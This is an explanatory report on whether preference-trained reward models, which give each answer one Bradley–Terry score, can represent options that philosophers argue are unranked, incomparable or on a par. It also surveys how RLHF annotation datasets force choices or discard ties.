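# Can preference-trained reward models represent values that resist complete ranking?

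## What is a reward model, and what is a complete ranking?

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single number to each possible answer to a prompt, with higher numbers for answers people are more likely to prefer. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train reward models on human comparisons of answers and then use the reward models' scores to adjust their language models. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

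Given any two numerical scores, either one is higher or they are equal. Many philosophers hold that the options people face cannot always be ordered this way. For example, studying law may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as studying philosophy. If these philosophers are right, it is unclear how a method that turns every judgement into a number would handle such a pair.

### From comparisons to scores

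RLHF starts from the observation that people can often recognise what they want even when they can't write it as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip came closer to the goal. One network learned to predict their answers, and a second learned to behave in ways the first scored highly. About an hour of human judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a usable formula.

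In 2022, OpenAI extended the method to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT, in three steps that Lambert (2025) treats as the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first trained the model on roughly 10,000 question-and-answer examples. They then collected comparisons on some 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, they trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores.

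To collect comparisons, the developer shows an annotator two answers to a prompt, from the same model or different ones. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws from those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The dataset keeps the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

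Annotation screens vary. Some offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Lambert notes that others use an eight-point scale, which has no middle, so the annotator has to favor one option. A comparison in which the annotator must pick a winner is called a forced choice. Christiano and colleagues let annotators pick a winner, mark two clips as equally good, or report that they couldn't compare them.

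To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace the layer that outputs words with a small "head" that outputs one number. The network converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the smallest LLaMA model). The head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

What connects scores to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

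P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If A scores 3.2 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 2.2, exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, and the probability is 1/1.11, or about 0.9. Equal scores give 0.5. Doubling the difference to 4.4 gives roughly 0.99. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

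The predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. A score of 3.2 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Training searches for weights that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the model scores A 2.2 higher than B, the loss is about 0.1 if the annotator chose A and about 2.3 if the annotator chose B. An optimiser then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the average loss. If annotators saw one pair many times and chose A nine times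 in ten, the average loss would be lowest at a score difference of 2.2, because the formula converts that difference to a probability of 0.9. In practice, the comparisons cover thousands of different pairs, and the network has to learn which features of the text are associated with being chosen.

### From scores to behaviour

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

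*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the exact solution to this trade-off. The ideal trained model's probability for each answer is the answer's starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. The result depends heavily on β. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 2.2, the trained model gives the higher-scoring one about nine times as often as the other when β is 1, and about eighty times as often when β is 0.5. With no penalty, it gives the top-scoring answer every time. A moderate preference among annotators can therefore become near-uniform behaviour in the model.

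Not every developer trains a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, though Raheja and Pochhi point out that it still uses the Bradley–Terry formula. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer, much recent training uses automatic checks instead of human preferences. According to Lambert, preference training mainly shapes style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. Advice on personal or moral matters can't be checked automatically either, and we would most expect to find options that resist ranking there.

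### What makes a ranking complete

The usual definition of a ranking starts with one relation, "at least as good as". *Preferences* (Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) uses it to define "better than" and "equally good". A is better than B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. A and B are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. Economists and philosophers call this indifference when the comparison expresses someone's preferences.

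Two conditions then do most of the work:

- **Completeness.** For every two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

An order that meets both conditions is a complete ranking, with ties allowed. Finishing times in a footrace produce a complete ranking because, for any two runners, either one was faster or they tied, and if Ann beat Ben and Ben beat Carla, then Ann beat Carla.

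Preferences need not be complete or transitive. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff observe that a person choosing among five objects, who knows which one they like best, does not need to rank the other four. In a well-known counterexample to transitivity, each of a thousand cups of coffee contains one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems exactly as good as the next, yet a person who takes coffee unsweetened will clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

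Two options are unranked when neither is better and they are not equally good. If two options are equally good, a slightly improved version of one must be better than the other. Philosophers who believe in unranked options argue that in some cases the improved version is still not better. Unranked options are easy to mistake for equally good ones, because in both cases a person may favor neither when asked to choose.

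A person can give up completeness without giving up transitivity. Lambert describes two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt answer tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and some rest. A third answer could be the blunt one with a spelling mistake in it. Somebody might judge the clean blunt answer better than the misspelt one, but hold that neither is better than, worse than or equal to the warm one. Their order is incomplete, but it is transitive and contains no contradiction. Scores can respect the first judgement, say 1.1 for the clean version and 1.0 for the misspelt one. But the warm answer needs a score too, and any number will place it above, below or level with each of the others, which is more than the person was willing to assert.

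Preferences can be complete without being transitive. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other two balls seem to match those in box 2. The buyer prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. The buyer has a preference between every pair of boxes, but these preferences form a cycle. No scores can reproduce it, because box 1 would need a higher score than box 2, box 2 a higher score than box 3, and box 3 a higher score than box 1.

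### Four things that people confuse

Discussions of hard comparisons often confuse four situations: the values have no common unit, the options are unranked, nobody knows the ranking, or people disagree. The presentation example shows how these differ.

There is no unit in which to measure both candour and comfort, so the two values are incommensurable. It does not follow that answers differing in candour and comfort are unranked. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, makes the point with justice and mercy. These plausibly share no unit, yet a state policy of proportionate punishment does more for political legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. In the same way, an answer that gives up a sliver of candour for a great deal of comfort may simply be better. (The implication does hold in the other direction: options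 whose value can be measured in one unit can always be ranked.)

Ignorance is a different case. Perhaps the warm answer would help this user more, but the annotator can't tell. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff say that gaps of this kind have exactly one resolution, which can be reached by finding out more or thinking harder. They contrast these with gaps that could be filled in several ways, none of them already settled, and with gaps that cannot be filled at all. They mention the choice between losing the pyramids at Giza and losing the giant panda as a possible case of the last kind, and more facts would not obviously help there.

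Finally, annotators can disagree even when each has a complete ranking. One may firmly rank the warm answer first and another the blunt one, in which case the group has no shared ranking. Some apparent disagreements are not real, because the annotators are answering different questions. Chang insists that options are better or worse only in some respect, and two annotators told to pick the "better" answer may be judging different respects, such as how soothing it is and how useful it is.

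Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in different ways. Joseph Raz uses them interchangeably. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves "incommensurable" for the lack of a common unit and "incomparable" for options between which no positive relation holds. A positive relation describes how two options compare, not only how they don't. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, follow Chang on "incomparable" but call two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equally good. This report uses the terms as defined below.

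| Term | Meaning | What others call it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | An order, ties allowed, that is both complete and transitive | "Total order" or "total preorder" in technical papers |
| Unranked options | Neither is better, and they are not equally good | "Incomparable" in most machine-learning papers; "incommensurable" in Raz and in Andersson and Hsieh |
| Incommensurable values | Values with no common unit of measurement | Chang uses the term this way |
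| Incomparable options | Unranked, with no positive relation of any kind between them | Raz also calls these "incommensurable" |
| Options on a par | Comparable, yet neither better, worse nor equally good | A fourth relation that Chang defends and others reject |

### Why the question matters

Standard reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this assumption restricts RLHF to transitive preferences that a single score can express. Lambert writes, more informally, that preference modelling at best compresses many dimensions of reward into one number.

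Defenders of reward models can reasonably reply that the score predicts which answer an annotator would choose, and that such a prediction need not be a theory of what is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes roughly this view, treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation whose merit is the simple loss it provides. This seems right about how the reward model is fitted, but less so about the reinforcement-learning step that follows, which optimizes for higher scores regardless of what produced the difference.

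Someone might ask a chatbot whether to move home to care for a parent or keep a job abroad. If one option is better, the chatbot should recommend it. If the two are unranked, no fact about which is better supports consistently recommending one, and a slight lean among annotators could lead the chatbot to give everyone who asks the same recommendation. When a system acts on a person's behalf instead of advising them, the person may never learn that there was a choice. Many philosophers, including Chang, think a choice between two options is justified only if the options can be compared. On that view, even a careful human can't make a justified choice between options that can't be compared, and giving the options scores doesn't make the choice justified.

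## Are there options that no complete ranking can order?

The most influential argument that some options are unranked asks whether a slight improvement to one option makes it better than its rival. Philosophers call it the small-improvement argument. According to Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), Ronald de Sousa published the first version in 1974, though the statistician Leonard Savage had used similar premises twenty years earlier to tell preference apart from indifference. Joseph Raz, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Chang herself later applied the argument to value. An example from Raz and Chang compares a career as a clarinettist with a career as a lawyer:

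1. The music career is neither better nor worse than the legal career.
2. The music career with an extra ten dollars in salary is better than the music career without it.
3. The music career with the extra ten dollars is not better than the legal career.

Suppose the two original careers were equally good. Anything better than one would then be better than the other. By premise 2, the better-paid music career is better than the original music career, so it would also be better than the legal career, which contradicts premise 3. The original careers are therefore not equally good, and since premise 1 rules out either being better, they are unranked.

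The argument works only if "better" means the same thing throughout. De Sousa's version compared two options by utility and then added another value, such as justice, to one of them. Chang points out that the added value may be irrelevant to the original comparison, so she holds a single standard fixed, here goodness as a career.

Anyone who believes in a complete ranking has to reject premise 1 or premise 3. If one career is better, premise 1 is false. If they are equally good, premise 3 is false, because adding ten dollars to one would make it better than the other. They also have to explain why the false premise looks true, which is harder.

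### Incomparable, or on a par?

Raz and Sinnott-Armstrong accept all three premises and conclude that such options are incomparable. Andersson and Herlitz, in the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, credit Raz with turning the argument into a general test, under which two options are not equal if neither is better and one can be improved without becoming better than the other.

Raz also argues, without relying on small improvements, that certain relationships partly consist in refusing to compare them with money. On his view, someone who would sell time with their spouse at the right price has misunderstood marriage. This may well show that people should refuse some trades, but it doesn't show that the marriage and the money are unranked, since the marriage could be far better.

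Chang accepts the three premises too, but denies that the careers are incomparable. In her chaining argument, she makes the music career worse in a single respect, say by cutting the salary a little at a time, until it is clearly worse than the legal career. "Worse" is a comparison, so the two are now comparable. She then restores the salary in small steps. Chang holds that when two options are very different in kind, a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If she is right, the careers are still comparable at the original salary.

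Together, the two arguments imply that the original careers are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, parity. She says that two careers on a par differ in kind but belong to the same neighbourhood of goodness, and that the difference between them has a size but favours neither. When one option is better, the difference favours that option, and when two are equally good, there is no difference in value.

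Parity and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases neither option is better. But parity is a positive relation between options, whereas incomparable options, as Chang defines them, stand in no positive relation at all. Chang's doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), argues that no bearers of value are incomparable.

Derek Parfit held a related view that comparisons can be imprecise. Achieving a lifetime's goal adds much more to a life than a gourmet meal does, but no number of units measures how much more. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, accepts this but thinks Parfit was wrong to keep to three basic relations and treat "imprecisely equal" as a kind of equality. The career example illustrates her objection. If the music and legal careers were equal in any ordinary sense, a raise for the clarinettist would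 break the tie.

The chaining argument is less secure than the small-improvement argument. Its main principle resembles the reasoning in the ancient paradox of the heap: removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Andersson and Herlitz note that several philosophers have questioned whether the argument is sound. It also seems plausible that one small raise can't turn a music career that is clearly worse than the legal one into a career that isn't worse. But repeating that step often enough leads to the conclusion that the original music career is worse than the legal career, which Chang denies. She might reply that losing all comparability is a more drastic change than going from worse to on a par, but someone who doesn't already believe in parity has little reason to accept this. Even if the chaining argument fails, the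 careers could still be unranked, and Raz's view would again be a possible explanation.

### A ranking that nobody knows

On the epistemic view, either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but people can't tell which. The philosopher Donald Regan defends complete comparability for G. E. Moore's sense of "good" by appealing to what practical reason requires. If a choice needs a comparison to justify it, and people can make justified choices between careers, then those careers must be comparable.

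An epistemicist usually rejects premise 1, holding that someone who says "neither is better" just can't tell which is better. This is a natural explanation of the career case. Nobody knows how forty years in an orchestra would compare with forty years in a law firm, and ten dollars is trivial beside that uncertainty.

Chang replies with a case that leaves much less room for ignorance. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and asks only which tastes better to them right now. Neither does, and adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it taste better than the sorbet. If the improvement seems too small to notice reliably, Chang suggests adding more cream and some cinnamon until the pie has definitely improved. The person has authority over how things taste to them, so there is no hidden fact about which tastes better. *Hard Choices* mentions empirical work suggesting that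 people do make judgements of this pattern.

She makes a similar case with pain. A patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches may sensibly judge that neither would hurt less and that they wouldn't hurt equally. For choices such as careers, where nobody has this authority, she argues that a person needs practical certainty rather than knowledge, and that how much confidence this takes depends on what is at stake. A person on the way to work can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check, but they would need to be surer that they hadn't left a baby in a hot car. In the same way, a person can be sure enough that two careers are unranked to act on that judgement.

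The dessert example counts against the epistemic view, but less than Chang suggests, because people may know how each dessert tastes and still be poor at comparing two very different pleasures. And if authority over one's own tastes is what removes the ignorance, extending the result to careers is risky, because people lack that authority there. One attraction of the variants in *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* is that their bigger improvements make the margin-of-error explanation less plausible. The paper ends by arguing that an option with one good feature and one bad one can fail to be positive, negative or even roughly neutral overall, which is stranger than an ordinary hard case.

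### A vague boundary

John Broome, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, argues that hard comparisons are borderline cases of "better". "Bald" also has borderline cases, since for some men there seems to be no definite answer to whether they are bald.

Broome relies on a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. A vague word has many acceptable ways of becoming precise, known as sharpenings, and a sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. To see how this applies to careers, suppose that a career's goodness depended only on fulfilment and pay. The music career gets 8 for fulfilment and 4 for pay, while the legal career gets 4 and 8. Let w be the weight on fulfilment and 1 − w the weight on pay. The difference between the two totals is then

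(8w + 4(1 − w)) − (4w + 8(1 − w)) = 8w − 4

The music career is better if w is above 0.5. But if the meaning of "good career" settles only that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, neither career is definitely better.

If the clarinettist gets a small raise, so that the pay score goes from 4 to 4.1, the better-paid music career beats the legal career when w is above about 0.494. Premise 2, that the raise is an improvement, is true on every weighting in the range. Premise 1 is true only at exactly 0.5, where the original careers tie. Premise 3 is true only at or below about 0.494. No weighting makes premises 1 and 3 true together, so the argument definitely fails, although neither of those premises is definitely false. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) say in *The case for comparability* that the argument is appealing because people correctly notice that neither career is definitely better, and then conclude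 too quickly that neither is better.

This explanation leaves open whether some other pairs are unranked for a different reason. Broome's collapsing principle, from the 1990s, was meant to settle that question. Suppose A is definitely not better than B, but it is not definite that B is not better than A. The principle holds that B is then definitely better than A. The reasoning is that B has the stronger claim to be better, which is enough to make it better.

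Suppose we compare one fixed music career with a series of legal careers that runs from dreadful to superb. Legal careers in a middle zone are definitely unranked against the music career, and those above the zone are definitely better. Because "better" is vague, the border between the two regions should be blurred, with some legal careers that are neither clearly better than the music career nor clearly not better. For any such borderline case, it is definitely false that the music career is better, but not definitely false that the legal career is better. The collapsing principle then makes the legal career definitely better, which contradicts the assumption that it was borderline. So a zone of definitely unranked careers couldn't have a blurred upper edge, and the same reasoning applies to the lower edge.

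Broome no longer thinks the principle is always true, because of a counterexample by Luke Elson. When choosing a holiday, Elson prefers large countries to others, but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whFrance is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would require France to be definitely large. Broome considers the example contrived and thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. Dorr and colleagues agree with him that there are no unranked options, but they also reject the principle. Their example is a half-finished statue with a crown only partly soldered on, so it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue. It is therefore unclear whether the statue is heavier than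 the bronze it started with, although that bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue.

The vagueness account doesn't depend on the collapsing principle. Everyone agrees that "better" is somewhat vague, so we can use vagueness to explain the cases without adding a new assumption. Several philosophers whom Andersson and Herlitz cite think we should add further relations only if vagueness can't explain the cases. Broome also argues that vagueness explains gradual improvement. In the example above, half of the acceptable range of weights favoured the music career before the raise, and about 53 per cent favours it afterwards. Further raises would increase the share until every weighting agreed. Inside a zone where the careers are definitely unranked, a raise would bring the music career no closer to being better. Broome admits that a defender of such zones could introduce degrees in another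 way. His main argument concerns sequences of choices that leave someone worse off than they needed to be.

Chang thinks the vagueness account misses what is hard about hard cases. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can decide to call him bald, and nothing is left to find out. But a teacher who simply declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's hasn't settled which is more beautiful. Chang calls this open question "resolutional remainder".

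Dorr and colleagues answer with two series of careers that each gradually get better, arranged so that each career seems unranked against its neighbour in the other series. It seems wrong to call one career good and its neighbour not good. Yet if no two neighbours ever differ in this way, the best career can't be good unless the worst one is too. So there must be a boundary between good careers and the rest, and it must be vague. Declaring where "good career" begins would be no more satisfying than declaring the music career better. This reply seems right. Chang's examples show that people don't like to settle important evaluative questions by simply declaring an answer, but they may feel the same about vague words whenever much depends on the answer.

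### The case for universal comparability

Dorr and colleagues also give a positive argument about the logic of comparative words in general. Their thesis, Comparability, is that if two things can be assessed for some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. They apply this to "better", "funnier", "healthier" and every other genuine comparative. The condition that both things can be assessed for the quality excludes nonsensical questions, such as whether the square root of two is as tall as the Eiffel Tower.

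Their first evidence comes from inferences that speakers make without hesitation. A listener who is told that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's will conclude that Kyle's is better. This wouldn't follow if the papers could be unranked, because Taylor's could then fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. Opponents might say that people who talk this way are assuming the two papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues reply that such assumptions normally show up in "if" sentences as well. Someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" assumes that Ryan owns a Ferrari. But someone who says "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−" doesn't seem to assume anything about whether the papers can be ranked.

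A second argument uses a seemingly obvious principle that causes serious trouble for unranked options. The principle, called Strong Monotonicity, is this: if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. Suppose that a legal career is unranked against two music careers whose salaries differ by ten dollars, and that only the better-paid music career is good. If the legal career is good, it is better than the worse-paid music career. If it isn't good, the better-paid music career is better than it. Either way, it is ranked against one of them, which contradicts the first assumption. So the two music careers must both be good or both not be good. Repeating this reasoning for each further ten-dollar difference leads to the conclusion that either all careers are good or none are.

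A defender of unranked options could claim that the chain breaks at some salary, say $60,000, so that no legal career is unranked against both a music career paying less than that and one paying more. Dorr and colleagues find this arbitrary because the trade-offs on either side of that salary look the same. "Very good" and "extremely good" obey similar principles, and each would require another break.

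Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defend the possibility of incomparable values. One way to resist the principle is to say that a good career is one that is better than some benchmark, such as an ordinary office job. The music career might be better than the office job, while the legal career is unranked against the office job. The music career would then be good and the legal career wouldn't, but it wouldn't follow that the music career is better than the legal one. A person who already accepts unranked options can therefore read "good" in a way that makes the principle false. But they must then say that an inference almost everyone accepts is mistaken.

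*The case for comparability* also offers a second diagnosis of the small-improvement argument. When the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to ask whether one more term of teaching would have made one of them better. "Equally good" is often a coarse judgement. In that sense, neither the music career nor the legal career is better, and premise 1 is true. Premise 2 draws attention to a difference of ten dollars, which calls for a finer sense of "better". On this account, no single sense of "better" makes all three premises true.

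In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use Comparability to argue that everybody has complete preferences, but they admit that some readers will take such conclusions as a reason to reject it. They also allow that philosophers may define technical relations that leave some options unranked, provided nobody confuses these with the ordinary meaning of "better". The ordinary meaning matters for reward models because annotators usually answer a question in ordinary language. If Dorr and colleagues are right, "Which answer is better?" has a true reply whenever both answers can be assessed, which may be "neither, they're equal", though the question may still have no definite reply.

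### More than one permissible preference

Wlodek Rabinowicz starts from preferences instead. On his account, one option is better than another if a person is rationally required to prefer it. Two options are equally good if a person is required to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if a person may rationally prefer either one.

Rabinowicz's account makes all three premises of the small-improvement argument true. One reasonable person may rank the legal career above both music careers, while another may rank it below both. Nobody may rank the worse-paid music career above the better-paid one. So the raise is an improvement, but it doesn't require anyone to prefer music to law. Unlike Chang, Rabinowicz doesn't have to treat parity as basic, since he defines it in terms of ordinary preferences and permissibility.

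His framework also allows other relations. Faced with two options, a person can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude. Each of these four responses may be permissible or not, but at least one must be, which gives 2⁴ − 1, or 15, possible relations. If the only permissible response is to have no settled attitude, the options are incomparable in the strict sense. Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz later developed the approach to allow degrees of commensurability.

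The account needs a rule for which combinations of preferences are permissible. It is permissible to prefer the worse-paid music career to law, and also permissible to prefer law to the better-paid music career. But a person who had both preferences, and also preferred the better-paid music career to the worse-paid one, would have cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz argues that preferring one thing to another is favouring it more strongly, and that strengths of favouring can't form a cycle. Broome accepts that this excludes cycles at any one time, but objects that people can change what they favour between one choice and the next.

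Dorr and colleagues raise a more technical problem. Suppose a person may prefer A to B or be indifferent between them, but may not prefer B. Rabinowicz's account implies that A is at least as good as B and that B is not at least as good as A, which by the usual definition makes A better. But it also implies that A isn't better, because nobody is required to prefer A. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest treating their notion of "better" as a useful replacement for the ordinary one that needn't match it exactly. Dorr and colleagues think this changes the subject and leaves the original puzzles about betterness unsolved. Their objection has some force in philosophy but less in engineering, where a developer may have good reason to represent which preferences are reasonable, whatever the word "better" means.

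### What a reward model would have to represent

On Raz's view, neither the music career nor the legal career is better than the other, and they aren't equally good either. A faithful model would need to return no comparison for that pair while still ranking the better-paid music career above the worse-paid one. Giving the two original careers the same score wouldn't work, because any increase in one score would rank that career above the other.

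Parity would require a fourth output, in addition to better, worse and equal. Chang describes it as a difference that has a size but favours neither option. A single score per option can't represent this, because subtracting one score from another gives either zero, which has no size, or a positive or negative number, which favours one option.

If Broome is right, a scoring function amounts to one sharpening of "better", like choosing w = 0.52 when anything from 0.4 to 0.6 would be acceptable. It would rank every definite case correctly but be too precise about the borderline ones. A model could avoid this by keeping the whole range of weights, or by reporting how much of the range favours each option. If 53 per cent of the range favoured an option, that figure would look like a Bradley–Terry probability, which instead predicts how often annotators will choose the option. The two could differ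 because annotators might all choose the same way in a borderline case out of habit.

The epistemic view is the most favourable to reward models. If there is a hidden ranking, a number for each option is the right kind of representation, and the only problem, which could still be serious, is getting the numbers right. More comparisons help if annotators make independent mistakes, but not if they all make the same ones. Universal comparability also implies that a complete ranking has the right form, though if the boundary is vague, no particular ranking is definitely correct.

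On Rabinowicz's account, a model would need to represent the set of permissible preferences. A single scoring function could describe one person's complete ranking of the careers, but not the whole set. Two annotators who rank music and law in opposite ways might both be right, and averaging their answers would hide that. A developer also couldn't treat everyone's collected rankings as the set, because some annotators will have impermissible preferences.

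## Does reward modelling assume a complete ranking, and what does it learn when there is none?

Standard reward modelling assumes a complete ranking at three points. Annotators often have to name a winner, whether or not they think there is one. The reward model then gives every answer a number, and any two numbers can be ordered. Finally, reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more probable, whatever the reason for their higher scores. Fixing one of these points leaves the other two in place, so adding an "unranked" button to the annotation screen does little good if the model can store only one number per answer.

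*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single reward can't represent unranked options, which it calls preferential gaps. Its example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper is right about this limit, but how much harm it does depends on what the data contains and how training uses it.

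### What annotators can answer

The 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games did not force annotators to choose between two clips. When annotators called the clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues recorded half a vote for each, which pulls the two scores together. When annotators said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data. The reward model still scored both clips, using what it had learned from other pairs, but nothing in its training data showed that anyone had found them hard to compare. This may have mattered little, because someone who can't compare two clips of a second or two may just have seen too little.

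Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, think that leaving out such pairs loses information. They distinguish annotators who lack information, misunderstand the request or answer irrationally from annotators who see a real conflict between objectives, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. Researchers usually discard both kinds of answer, but the second kind shows where the objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues therefore record "incomparable" as a fourth label, alongside a preference either way and indifference.

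Most recent datasets give annotators fewer ways to avoid ranking two responses than the 2017 screen did. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from over 6,400 annotators. Each annotator chose one of six labels, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no middle option. The only alternative was to say that neither response was valid, and the researchers removed a pair if even one annotator said so. They also removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. If the remaining votes averaged roughly zero, the researchers published the pair but didn't use it to train their reward models. An annotator who thought two responses were unranked therefore had to favour one, and if colleagues favoured the other,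 the pair could be left out of training.

Other datasets allow ties, but researchers often discard them. In MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs, annotators could call one response significantly better, slightly better or tied, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). Ties made up 26 per cent of the annotations that *ResponseRank* (2025) started from, and its experiments used none of them for training or evaluation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, can also vote for a tie. They have been able to answer "both are bad" since 29 April 2023, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). In the sample of 7,738 votes used in *DIAL* (2026), 814 were ties and 1,494 were "both bad", so nearly 30 per cent had no winner. The main analysis excluded all of these votes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces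 a set of 6,858 website comparisons from the same platform and lists removing all ties among its quality-control steps.

Discarding ties removes a larger share of close comparisons than of others, and close comparisons are where we would expect to find any unranked pairs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4 per cent across pairs of models with plenty of votes on Chatbot Arena, rising to 21.1 per cent when the two models were closely matched.

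Keeping every label wouldn't fully solve the problem, because none of these datasets has a label that means "unranked". A tie is supposed to mean that two answers are equally good. "Both are bad" is a judgement about each answer separately, and one bad answer may still be better than another. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an annotation scheme that combines "both bad" and "cannot judge" in one label, so nobody can tell which the annotator meant.

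Some developers avoid hard comparisons by fixing priorities in advance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions on four criteria in a set order: whether the system should have answered at all, then faithfulness to the source, correctness and completeness. The first criterion on which two answers differ decides the winner. A slightly more faithful answer beats a much more complete one, and no conflict between the criteria can leave a pair unranked. Answers that match on every criterion tie. The researchers discarded these ties, which left 1,220 training pairs from 3,600 comparisons. Stipulating a complete ranking in this way may be reasonable in law, where an invented citation can ruin a case, but it would be harder to defend for advice about careers or family.

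### Why any score implies a ranking

Numbers form a complete ranking, so a reward model that gives each answer one number ranks every possible pair of answers, including pairs that no annotator saw. Using a larger network or a different formula for turning scores into probabilities doesn't change this.

A developer could treat two answers as unranked unless their scores differ by more than some margin, say 1, but this only partly solves the problem. Suppose that the pie in Chang's dessert example scores −0.6 when plain and 0.6 with cream, and that the sorbet scores 0. The creamy pie beats the plain one by 1.2, and the sorbet is within 1 of both. Now suppose that adding cinnamon clearly improves the creamy pie but still doesn't make it taste better than the sorbet. Each clear improvement must add more than 1, so the cinnamon pie must score more than 2 above the plain one. No score for the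 sorbet is within 1 of both, so a margin can't leave the sorbet unranked against all three versions of the pie.

A single score per answer has a statistical advantage. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares it with estimating a separate probability for every pair. Ten answers form 45 pairs but need only ten scores. When the data fit the single-score assumption, each score draws on all nine comparisons involving that answer, whereas each separate probability draws on one. Tan and colleagues also accept that much of a reward function's usefulness comes from its compactness, since a bare list of comparisons would take up a lot of space and give little guidance in new situations.

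### When scores can match the votes

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward function captures annotators' preferences if, whenever more than half of them prefer one answer to another, it gives the preferred answer the higher score. They prove that, for three or more answers with no exact ties, such a function exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

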